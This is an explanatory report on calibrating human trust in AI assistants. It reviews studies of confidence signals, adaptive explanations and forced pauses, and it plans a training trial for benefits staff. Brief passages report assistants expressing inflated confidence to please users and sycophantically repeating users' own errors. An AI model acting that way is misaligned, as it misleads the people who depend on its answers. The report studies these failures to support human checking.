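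Qazi and colleagues averaged confidence ratings from three language models of different families, which their registered plan lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was to be red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues posted these results as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review.

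The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, so they don't show how the signals affected physicians' scores on correct and flawed recommendations separately. If each case counted equally and the signals made no difference where the recommendation was correct, physicians must have gained about 15 points on the flawed ones. If a red or orange light also put them off correct recommendations and lowered their scores there by 5 points, they must have gained about 20 on the flawed ones. The difference matters a lot outside the trial, where an assistant is usually wrong in far fewer than half of cases. With a gain of 20 points on flawed recommendations and a loss of 5 on correct ones, the signals would lower the average score whenever the assistant was wrong less than 20% of the time.

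The lights may also have detected errors more easily than they would in a hospital, because the researchers planted the errors, and a model that reads a recommendation afresh has a fair chance of noticing an inserted error. ChatGPT's own mistakes could be harder to catch, because one of the three raters in the plan was the same model and the other two may have learned the same mistakes from similar texts. The physicians also saw two signals at once, so the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything.

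Everyone in the trial had AI training, so the trial tested what the signals add to training, not whether they can replace it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations lowered trained physicians' scores by about 14 points. A gain of 7.6 points would offset about half of that loss, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and can't be compared closely.

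### What a confidence score has to get right

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the assistant is right at that score. Of the answers given 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is found by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the officer's assistant gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 70%, of which 28 are right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

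To be useful, confidence scores must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as having a low calibration error. This assistant is right on 76 of its 100 answers. If it gave every answer a score of 76%, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help the officer decide which answers to check.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effects of informative and misleading confidence labels. They gave 184 adults 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with a label describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles, the label matched the AI's accuracy, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven,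 the label was reversed, and on the other five it showed moderate confidence.

People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over their own first answers (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the labels fitted, and by 2 points (0 to 4) when the labels were reversed. Nobody saw the advice without labels, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the labels from that of the advice.

The reversed labels did harm in two ways. People were more likely to give up a right answer of their own when the AI was highly confident in a wrong one. And people who had started out wrong mostly kept their answer when the AI was only slightly confident in the right one, though most switched when its confidence was high. A trainer worried about overtrust might look only for an overconfident AI's errors and miss the correct advice that people reject when the confidence label is too low.

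The labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated" fitted every time by definition, whereas one in five answers with an ordinary calibrated score of 80% is wrong. The 20 points may therefore be more than an ordinary calibrated score would achieve. On the other hand, only eight of the 15 labels that expressed high or low confidence over the whole session fitted, so people had little reason to rely much on them. The labels also fitted on the same puzzles for everyone, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in difficulty between the puzzles could have affected the results.

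People rated the AI's help as more useful when its confidence was high than when it was low (2.48 compared with 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label fitted made a much smaller difference (2.21 compared with 2.09). A vendor that adjusts its assistant to please users could therefore make it express more certainty than it should.

### Telling people that the scores are off

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that few users notice when an assistant's confidence scores are too high and allow for it. They had 126 people identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options each time, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw confidence scores that averaged 70%, matching the AI's accuracy, while the other two saw averages of 60% and 80%. In a second experiment with another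 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave feedback on every practice task and on the AI's overall performance.

| Average score (the AI was right 70% of the time) | Noticed the mismatch unaided | Recognised it after being told, with feedback | Gain in accuracy from the advice, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points |
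| 70% | – | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points |

Most people in the first experiment thought that misleading scores were about right, which isn't surprising because they did not learn which answers were correct. Even with feedback, a person would have to keep count over roughly 80 marked answers before a gap of 10 points stood out clearly from chance. The scores still influenced what people did. The misuse rate, or how often people wrongly followed the AI, was 41% with inflated scores and 28% with accurate ones. The disuse rate, for correct advice that people rejected, was 83% with scores that were too low and 73% with accurate ones.

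About three quarters of the people in the second experiment recognised that the scores were off. They became more cautious but no better at judging the advice. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, and their results did not improve significantly. Someone who learns that the scores are 10 points too high only needs to subtract 10 points, but people also lowered their trust in the AI's predictions, which were exactly as accurate as in the first experiment.

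Because the researchers combined the disclosure with feedback, they can't say which of the two lowered trust. They also compared people from two separate experiments without randomly assigning them to one or the other. Still, an employer who finds that an assistant's scores are inflated should ask the vendor to correct them, because a notice to staff may replace one kind of error with another.

### Adjusting the help to the user's trust

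The same message may be useful to someone who trusts an assistant too much and harmful to someone who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore propose that an assistant vary its help according to the user's trust. They tested this with lay people who answered school science questions and with doctors, recruited online, who diagnosed invented patients. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

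When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. In these disagreements, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Across both tasks, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, compared with about 0.4 between trust and behaviour in the studies described earlier. But Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the behaviour of everyone who gave the same trust rating, which removes most individual differences and so inflates the correlation. They also did not assign trust at random, and a doctor who is unsure of her own knowledge may both trust the AI more and be easier to mislead.

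The researchers assigned the help at random. One version of the assistant added three or four sentences supporting its answer whenever the user's trust was 4 or lower. At those moments, users rejected correct advice 13 to 31% less often, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. Another version gave reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever trust was above 8, and users then accepted wrong advice 10 to 23% less often. In both cases, final decisions at those moments became more accurate. Each condition had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

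Showing explanations with every answer worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate overall, and constant reasons for doubt made people with high trust do worse when the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see supporting explanations see so many misleading ones that they lose trust in them, and that people who always see reasons for doubt stop examining them closely.

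This system would be hard for an office to copy. The researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from people's behavior, so the assistant would have to ask the officer to rate her trust after every answer. Participants also learned the correct answer after each problem, which kept their trust in line with the AI's record. The officer discovers few errors, so her trust might climb to 9 and stay there. She would then see reasons for doubt beside nearly every answer, which is close to the constant version that worked less well.

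### Making people stop and think

Some designs interrupt people without giving them new information, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The software might make people wait before they decide, or hide the advice until they have entered their own answer, so that a busy user cannot skip this step. Srinivasan and Thomason say their findings extend the work of Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on cognitive forcing and AI advice.

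In one experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before a final decision whenever their trust was above 8. On the science questions, this meant people accepted wrong advice less often and answered more accurately. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before its answer, did not help. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning, so an employer could hardly use such a message honestly.

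A forced pause uses up time and goodwill. If the officer asks 40 questions a day, a ten-second pause on each adds up to less than seven minutes, which is little compared with an error that costs a colleague 400 euros. But she will notice the delay mostly on answers that were fine, and she can avoid it by using another chatbot on her phone. People in the puzzle experiment found an AI less useful when it merely expressed doubt, so they may be even less happy with one that makes them wait.

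A pause also helps only people who have relevant knowledge to apply. Unlike the officer, the lay participants had some, because they got 67% of the science questions right without the AI, when guessing would have given them 50%.

Asking people to assess the AI may not help either. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan the medical histories of 20 real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Half of them also had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. That group got 41.5% of the cases right and the others got 46%, a difference that chance could explain.

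With ten physicians in each group, the study could easily have missed a small benefit, but it provides better evidence about a large one. Sakamoto and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an improvement of 15 points, which is well outside their confidence interval of about a 4-point improvement to about a 13-point loss.

The correct diagnosis was on the list in half of the cases. Physicians answered yes in 87% of those cases, but also in 64% of the cases where it was missing. This suggests that the question didn't help because it prompted them to judge the list without giving them any means of judging it, which is the first explanation that Sakamoto and colleagues offer. They also suggest that automation bias played a part, that the other group may have been assessing the AI anyway, and that a more specific question, such as where the inconsistencies are, might have worked better. At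 the end, the physicians who had answered the question typically put the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. That difference could also be due to chance, but it raises the concern that asking people to assess an AI could increase overtrust.

Physicians made the correct diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% where they had judged it wrongly. Sakamoto and colleagues think this suggests that better calibration could improve diagnosis, but it may only mean that a physician who recognises the disease can also see whether it is on the list. The researchers propose a larger trial with about 158 participants, in which physicians would know the AI's accuracy in advance and the software would alert them when they trusted the AI too much or too little.

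### Choosing between a signal and a course

None of these experiments compared built-in help with training directly. The Berlin researchers counted the students who followed a wrong diagnosis, while Qazi and colleagues report an overall score for diagnostic reasoning, so their figures don't show which method works better. But a signal, unlike a planned failure, can show people which answers to doubt even if they can't judge for themselves. For the officer, a good signal is therefore likely to help more with wrong advice than another exercise with staged errors.

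Suppose the assistant gives her 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a red light appears on 15 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. If she looks up every red answer in a reliable source, she catches 15 errors with 23 look-ups. If she looked up 23 answers at random instead, she would catch four or five.

The red light's effect on correct advice depends on how she responds to it. If she looks something up whenever it turns red, the eight false alarms only take up her time. If she assumes the answer is wrong and discards it, she loses eight correct answers. The participants in Li and colleagues' second experiment tended to reject advice when they learned that the scores were inaccurate, and nobody had taught them a better response. Training has a similar problem, since some of the onboarding rules described earlier made people doubt the assistant on the wrong questions. But a short lesson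 on what a red light means would be easy to add to a course.

Built-in help has the advantage of still being there when an error occurs, but whether people still pay attention to it by then is unknown. The participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's study worked through only 30 problems, and Qazi and colleagues planned a single session of about 75 minutes. Even within those 30 problems, explanations that appeared every time helped less than occasional ones, so over a year people could stop noticing a light that is always on the screen. Built-in help also ends if the company switches to an assistant without it, while a habit of looking up an assistant's limits would carry over.

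A signal's greatest weakness is that it can be wrong too. Suppose the government raises the earnings limit in January, and all three models that rate the answers learned the old figure. They agree with the outdated answer, and the light turns green. By then the officer may have stopped checking green answers, much as she once stopped checking the assistant, so the light makes this error more likely to get through. The employer can test how far to rely on the light by running it on the office's marked questions, counting the wrong answers under each colour, and repeating the count whenever the vendor changes any of the models. Until it has done so, the officer should look up every current limit, even when the light is green.

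## Building a course and testing whether it worked

Suppose the personnel officer works for a group of companies where 112 staff use the same assistant to answer questions about state benefits. The group wants to train them and find out whether the training was worth the time. None of the studies described so far tested a whole course on people like these, so a plan has to draw on experiments with other people and tasks, and some of its choices are judgement calls.

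The best evidence on how such staff behave without training comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance and asked them not to look anything up. Ninety-four of the caseworkers saw, with each question, a chatbot suggestion that the researchers had prepared in advance to be right or wrong. Caseworkers who saw suggestions averaged 70% correct, compared with 49% for those who didn't.

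However, on the 35 questions that some people saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 38% without a suggestion to 18.5% with the wrong one. On the four easiest of these questions, it fell from 75% to 30%, so people gave up answers they would probably have got right alone. A good course would reduce the harm from wrong suggestions while keeping the benefit of correct ones.

### The schedule

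| When | Course group (56 people) | Comparison group (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Baseline test | Baseline test |
| Week 1 | Half-day course | Usual half-day workshop |
| Week 2 | Test on new cases | Test on new cases |
| Week 8 | Repeat test, then all results | Repeat test, then all results and the course |
| After the next model change | Test with the new version's answers | The same test |

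The trainer randomly assigns people to the course or to the usual workshop, where staff try the assistant on their own tasks with no staged errors. The workshop is a better comparison than no training because the employer would otherwise provide it, and because both groups then spend the same amount of time on benefits questions.

Colleagues who share an office may tell each other what they learned, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the course's effect. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other would prevent this but require many more people.

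### The baseline test

Each test contains 40 enquiries from invented employees, with an answer from the assistant to each. In the marked record from the earlier example, a quarter of the assistant's answers about benefits were wrong, once letter-shortening is left out. The test has the same mix:

| Kind of question | Answers | With a false statement | With something missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | 20 | 1 | 1 |
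| Current limits | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Exceptions for people with two jobs | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 4 |

The 30 correct answers show whether people become too suspicious. Ten more questions, answered without the assistant, measure how well people know benefits law, so the trainer can tell if they have simply learned more of it.

Staff should write a reply to each employee, or say that the answer needs confirming, with the handbook available as usual. Asking them to find the errors would make them more alert than they are at work. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested physicians in a similar way. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and the researchers checked whether the errors in four of the drafts remained in the replies the physicians "sent". Epocrates,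 a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the participants did not adequately address the errors.

The trainer should use stored answers instead of a live chat. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items for a survival scenario and then consulted an assistant. People whose first rankings contained more errors got advice with more errors, and those whose own errors were repeated in the advice did worse in the end. In a live test, an officer who typed in her own wrong guess might therefore get a worse answer than her colleague, and the trainer could no longer compare the two officers.

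Nobody learns the results until after the week 8 test, because revealing them earlier would turn the tests into extra lessons. At the end of each test, the trainer should remind staff not to use its answers at work.

### Twenty minutes of instruction

The course starts with a specific warning. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of how people respond to AI errors and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard et al. describe the evidence for this as limited, but they cite one study in which it helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately in three domains.

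So the trainer tells staff that half of the assistant's answers about people with two jobs are wrong, that it sometimes gives last year's limits, and that it may leave out a form or a condition. She also tells them that 90% of its answers about who qualifies are right.

She tells staff that the practice will contain wrong answers, because they may resent the course if they feel tricked. She doesn't tell them how many, because they could then stop looking once they had found them all.

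### Practice with planned errors

The practice set contains 48 answers, 12 of them wrong. Four give an outdated figure, four misapply a rule and four leave something out. Each kind of error has to appear because, in the spacecraft simulation, people became warier only of the kind of failure they had experienced. With four examples of each kind, trainees can miss one, learn about it and then try to catch the next. The errors should come from the assistant's marked record, so that they resemble what staff will see at work.

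Twelve wrong answers out of 48 also keeps the error rate at 25%. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a simple model of how people combine what they hear about an assistant's reliability with what they see:

expected share right = (weight × stated share right + right answers seen) ÷ (weight + answers seen)

The weight is the number of answers that the trainer's statement counts as in the person's estimate. Suppose the weight is 20 and the trainer has said that 75% of answers about benefits are right. The statement then counts as 20 answers, 15 of them right. After 48 practice answers with 12 errors, the person would expect (15 + 36) ÷ 68, or 75%, of answers to be right. If half of the practice answers were wrong, the person would expect (15 + 24) ÷ 68, or 57%, and the course would have produced undertrust. Trattner has only simulated the theory, so these figures illustrate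 the risk but don't predict its size.

If an office's assistant is wrong on 5% of questions, a set of 48 answers would contain only two or three errors. The office would have to plant more and tell trainees afterwards that it had done so.

A third of the planted errors should be omissions, because omissions may be very common. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented statement. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, on software that writes up consultations, also found that omissions were more common than false statements. In the emergency department study, however, physicians writing by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the omissions may not have mattered. The omissions the trainer plants should therefore be ones that would change what the employee does,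 such as leaving out a form with a deadline.

Some exercises should be impossible to complete by copying the assistant. Trattner suggests asking which of several changes to a case would alter the correct answer. For example, the trainer could ask which of these would change the colleague's entitlement: taking a second job, moving to another department or working on different weekdays. The officer can't copy this from the assistant's answer to the original enquiry, so she has to find the rule and apply it.

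### When to reveal the errors

For the first 24 answers, trainees learn whether the assistant was right as soon as they decide what to do with its answer. In the experiments from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 21% of the time with such feedback and 48% of the time without it.

But feedback has limits. In the first of those experiments, students found out after each of four questions that the assistant had been wrong. It still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, which was chosen because they had been unsure of their own answer. The officer is unsure of most benefits questions, so besides a reason to doubt the assistant, she needs a way to act on that doubt.

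### A checking routine

The trainer demonstrates the following routine and trainees use it throughout the practice:

1. Write down your own answer, or "I don't know".
2. Open the official page and list what a complete answer needs, including conditions, figures, forms and deadlines.
3. Read the assistant's answer and mark each item on the list as present, missing or different.
4. Where the two differ, use the current official figure. If the page doesn't settle the question, ask a specialist.

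At work, staff would follow all four steps for questions about limits and exceptions, where errors are most common, and fewer steps for questions where a mistake would do little harm.

Making the list before reading the answer is meant to catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tested AI systems that check clinical notes, provides the best support for this. When asked for an overall score, the best of these systems scored the note with a missing fact lower in only 53% to 65% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to 79% when the software listed the important facts from the consultation without seeing the note, then checked the note for each one. Supplying the list but still asking for a single score produced only about a third of the improvement, so trainees should mark every item separately.

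When set to limit false alarms, the best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with an omission. Nobody has tested the routine on office staff, and people may do better or worse. The same paper cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions.

An assistant that cites its sources makes the routine quicker. Nava says the chatbot it built for caseworkers like those in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment draws on vetted sources and gives direct citations. Gosciak and colleagues point out that citations help only people with the time and motivation to follow them, and they are still studying whether citations improve accuracy.

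### Comparing the errors people think they caught with those they did

Six of the other 24 practice answers are wrong, and trainees get no feedback on any of the 24 until the end. They first write down how many answers they think were wrong and how many of those they caught. The trainer then shows them the real numbers.

*From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) proposes a comparison of this kind for trainee doctors who review notes drafted by AI. In the proposed simulation, trainees review notes with planted errors, rate how thoroughly they think they caught the errors, and compare that rating with how many they caught. The aim is to teach trainees how easily they miss errors, as well as where the AI makes errors.

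Suppose the officer rejects seven answers and believes that she has caught every error. Four of the seven were wrong and three were correct, and she accepted two other wrong answers, so she caught four of the six errors. The correct answers she rejected matter too, because someone who rejected all 24 answers would catch every error. With only six errors, each one she catches or misses changes her score by 17 percentage points, so the trainer should discuss the result with her rather than grade it.

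Raka and colleagues have not tested the exercise and say that their framework requires empirical validation. Perhaps the nearest evidence comes from *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), in which 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and judged which one a person had written. Without feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident, and immediate feedback largely removed this problem. That suggests people can learn when to doubt their own judgement. But judging who wrote a text is very different from checking an earnings limit, and these participants got feedback on their choices, not on how many errors they had caught.

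The half-day ends with a discussion of how people responded to the wrong answers, a step Shaikh and Eppich recommend for simulations with AI. They also say the field has no validated tools yet for assessing this kind of skill, so the trainer should rely on counts of accepted and rejected answers.

### New cases, six weeks later and after a model change

The test in week 2 uses new enquiries because people may remember the old ones. The trainer can write new ones with little effort by changing one fact in a familiar case so that the answer changes. In one of Gosciak and colleagues' questions, for example, an older client can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability cannot. The trainer should have two specialists confirm each answer, as Gosciak and colleagues did.

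Some of the new questions should concern an allowance that the course never mentioned. If staff check those answers better too, they have learned a routine that carries over. *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* used a similar test. Participants searched a simulated patient's electronic record for safety problems, discussed the results immediately, and later worked on a different patient. The paper reports that the learning carried over to the second case.

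The repeat test comes in week 8 to check whether the benefit lasts, since a course that works for only a week hardly justifies taking half a day. Trattner cites mixed evidence on how long training lasts. In studies that measured this, the effects of training against false claims faded within weeks or months. But rules for judging claims about medical treatments, taught in school lessons or a podcast, still helped people a year later. If the benefit fades, the trainer can follow Raka and colleagues' advice to spread practice over time, for example with four answers a month.

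When the vendor replaces the model, the trainer runs the questions again, builds a test from the new version's answers and gives it to staff before teaching them about the changes. This shows whether staff still follow old rules that no longer fit. Raka and colleagues expect that, as models improve, trainers may have to guard more against people undertrusting them by reflex. By the time the model is replaced, the comparison group will usually have taken the course, so this test can reveal a problem with the new version but can't show what the course contributed.

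### How an evaluation can mislead

Without a comparison group, the trainer would credit the course with improvements that would have happened anyway. Gosciak and colleagues' caseworkers became slightly more accurate as they worked through the 45 questions with suggestions, without any training. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that people who estimated credit ratings with an AI also improved over three sessions, with only experience and feedback on accuracy.

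Trust ratings alone could be a misleading measure of whether a course worked. In Gosciak and colleagues' study, people's opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (r = 0.04). Yet caseworkers who thought it more accurate scored higher, because even the worst version was about as accurate as they were alone. A course that only lowered their trust might therefore have lowered their scores. Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with a language model more, even when their decisions were less accurate.

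If the assistant's answers in a test were all wrong, someone who rejected everything would get full marks. The same habit would lower their score when the assistant is good. On hard questions, caseworkers without chatbot suggestions scored 22%. Those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, and would have scored 100% if they had followed it every time.

Even a test with the right mix makes people more alert, because they know somebody is watching. The trainer can partly get round this by sending each person a few fictional enquiries during normal work, on questions the assistant has recently got wrong. This shows whether people still check the assistant's answers when they are busy, and a wrong reply does no harm because the enquiry is fictional. Staff should agree to this in advance without knowing when the enquiries will arrive.

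If the assistant is wrong far more often in the test than at work, a harmful course can look harmless. Suppose a course reduces acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 35% and acceptance of correct answers from 95% to 90%. In a test with 30 correct and 10 wrong answers, people reject 1.5 more of each on average. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the course makes no difference overall. At work, with an assistant that is wrong on 10 of 200 questions, people would still reject 1.5 more wrong answers, but also 9.5 more correct ones. The trainer should therefore recalculate the result using the office's real error rate and how bad each mistake is there.

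Leaving inattentive people out of the results can also mislead. Almost 37% of Gosciak and colleagues' participants failed a difficult attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because staff at work are also distracted. The trainer should do the same. The trainer should also record how much people use the assistant, because someone who has stopped using it accepts none of its errors, even though the course hasn't taught her to use it well. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the caseworker chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

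### How many people the test needs

Suppose the comparison group accepts 50% of wrong answers and the employer would consider a fall to 35% worthwhile. The trainer wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If every judgement came from a different person, each group would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 167 judgements

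The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

In the test, however, each person judges ten wrong answers, and a careless person is likely to accept several of them. Ten judgements from one person therefore provide less information than one judgement from each of ten people. The design effect shows how many more judgements are needed. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgements, it is:

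1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

Each group then needs 167 × 2.8 ≈ 468 judgements. At ten judgements per person, that is about 47 people per group, or 94 across both groups. With 112 people, the trainer can lose 18 to illness, holidays and resignations and still have enough.

Planting more errors is a poor substitute for testing more people. If each person saw 20 wrong answers instead of ten, each group would still need about 40 people, and the test would take much longer if it kept the same mix of right and wrong answers. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 50% to 42.5%, would require about 193 people per group.

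The same 47 people per group are too few to rule out a modest loss on correct answers. With 30 correct answers per person and the same correlation, the test could reliably detect a fall from 95% to about 87%, but detecting a fall to 90% would take about 98 people per group. In the earlier example, a fall to 90% was enough to cancel the benefit. The trainer should report the range of losses consistent with the data, because "no significant difference" does not mean no loss.

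The calculation also doesn't account for differences between questions. If everyone saw the same ten errors, the course might look good only because those ten were easy to catch. This risk can be reduced by rotating several versions of the test so that each appears equally often in both groups at each stage.

An office with 20 staff can't run a convincing trial alone. It could pool its results with those of other offices that use the same assistant, or use the tests to find out which errors its own staff miss.

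### What the results would mean

Each result in the table is a difference between the course group and the comparison group, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers accepted, about as many correct ones, in weeks 2 and 8 | People tell right answers from wrong ones better, and the effect has lasted | Keep the course |
| Fewer wrong and fewer correct answers accepted | People may only have become more cautious; check d′ | Spend more time on what the assistant does well |
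| Fewer wrong answers accepted in week 2 but not in week 8 | The benefit has faded | Add short monthly practice |
| More false statements caught, but no more omissions | People check what is on the screen but not what is missing | Practise listing what a complete answer needs |
| Improvement only on the kinds of question taught | People learned the examples but don't use the routine elsewhere | Practise on more varied cases |
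| Both groups improve equally | The improvement probably comes from repeated testing or ordinary experience | Don't credit the course |
| More sources opened, but as many wrong answers accepted | People look things up but misread them or don't act on what they find | Ask them what the source said |
| Lower trust ratings, but no change in which answers people accept | The course changed opinions and not behaviour | Find out what stops people checking |
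| Better results in the tests, but not on fictional enquiries at work | People check when they expect errors or have time | Allow time for checks at work |
| After a model change, both groups reject more correct answers than before | People are applying old rules to the new version | Teach the new version's strengths and weaknesses |
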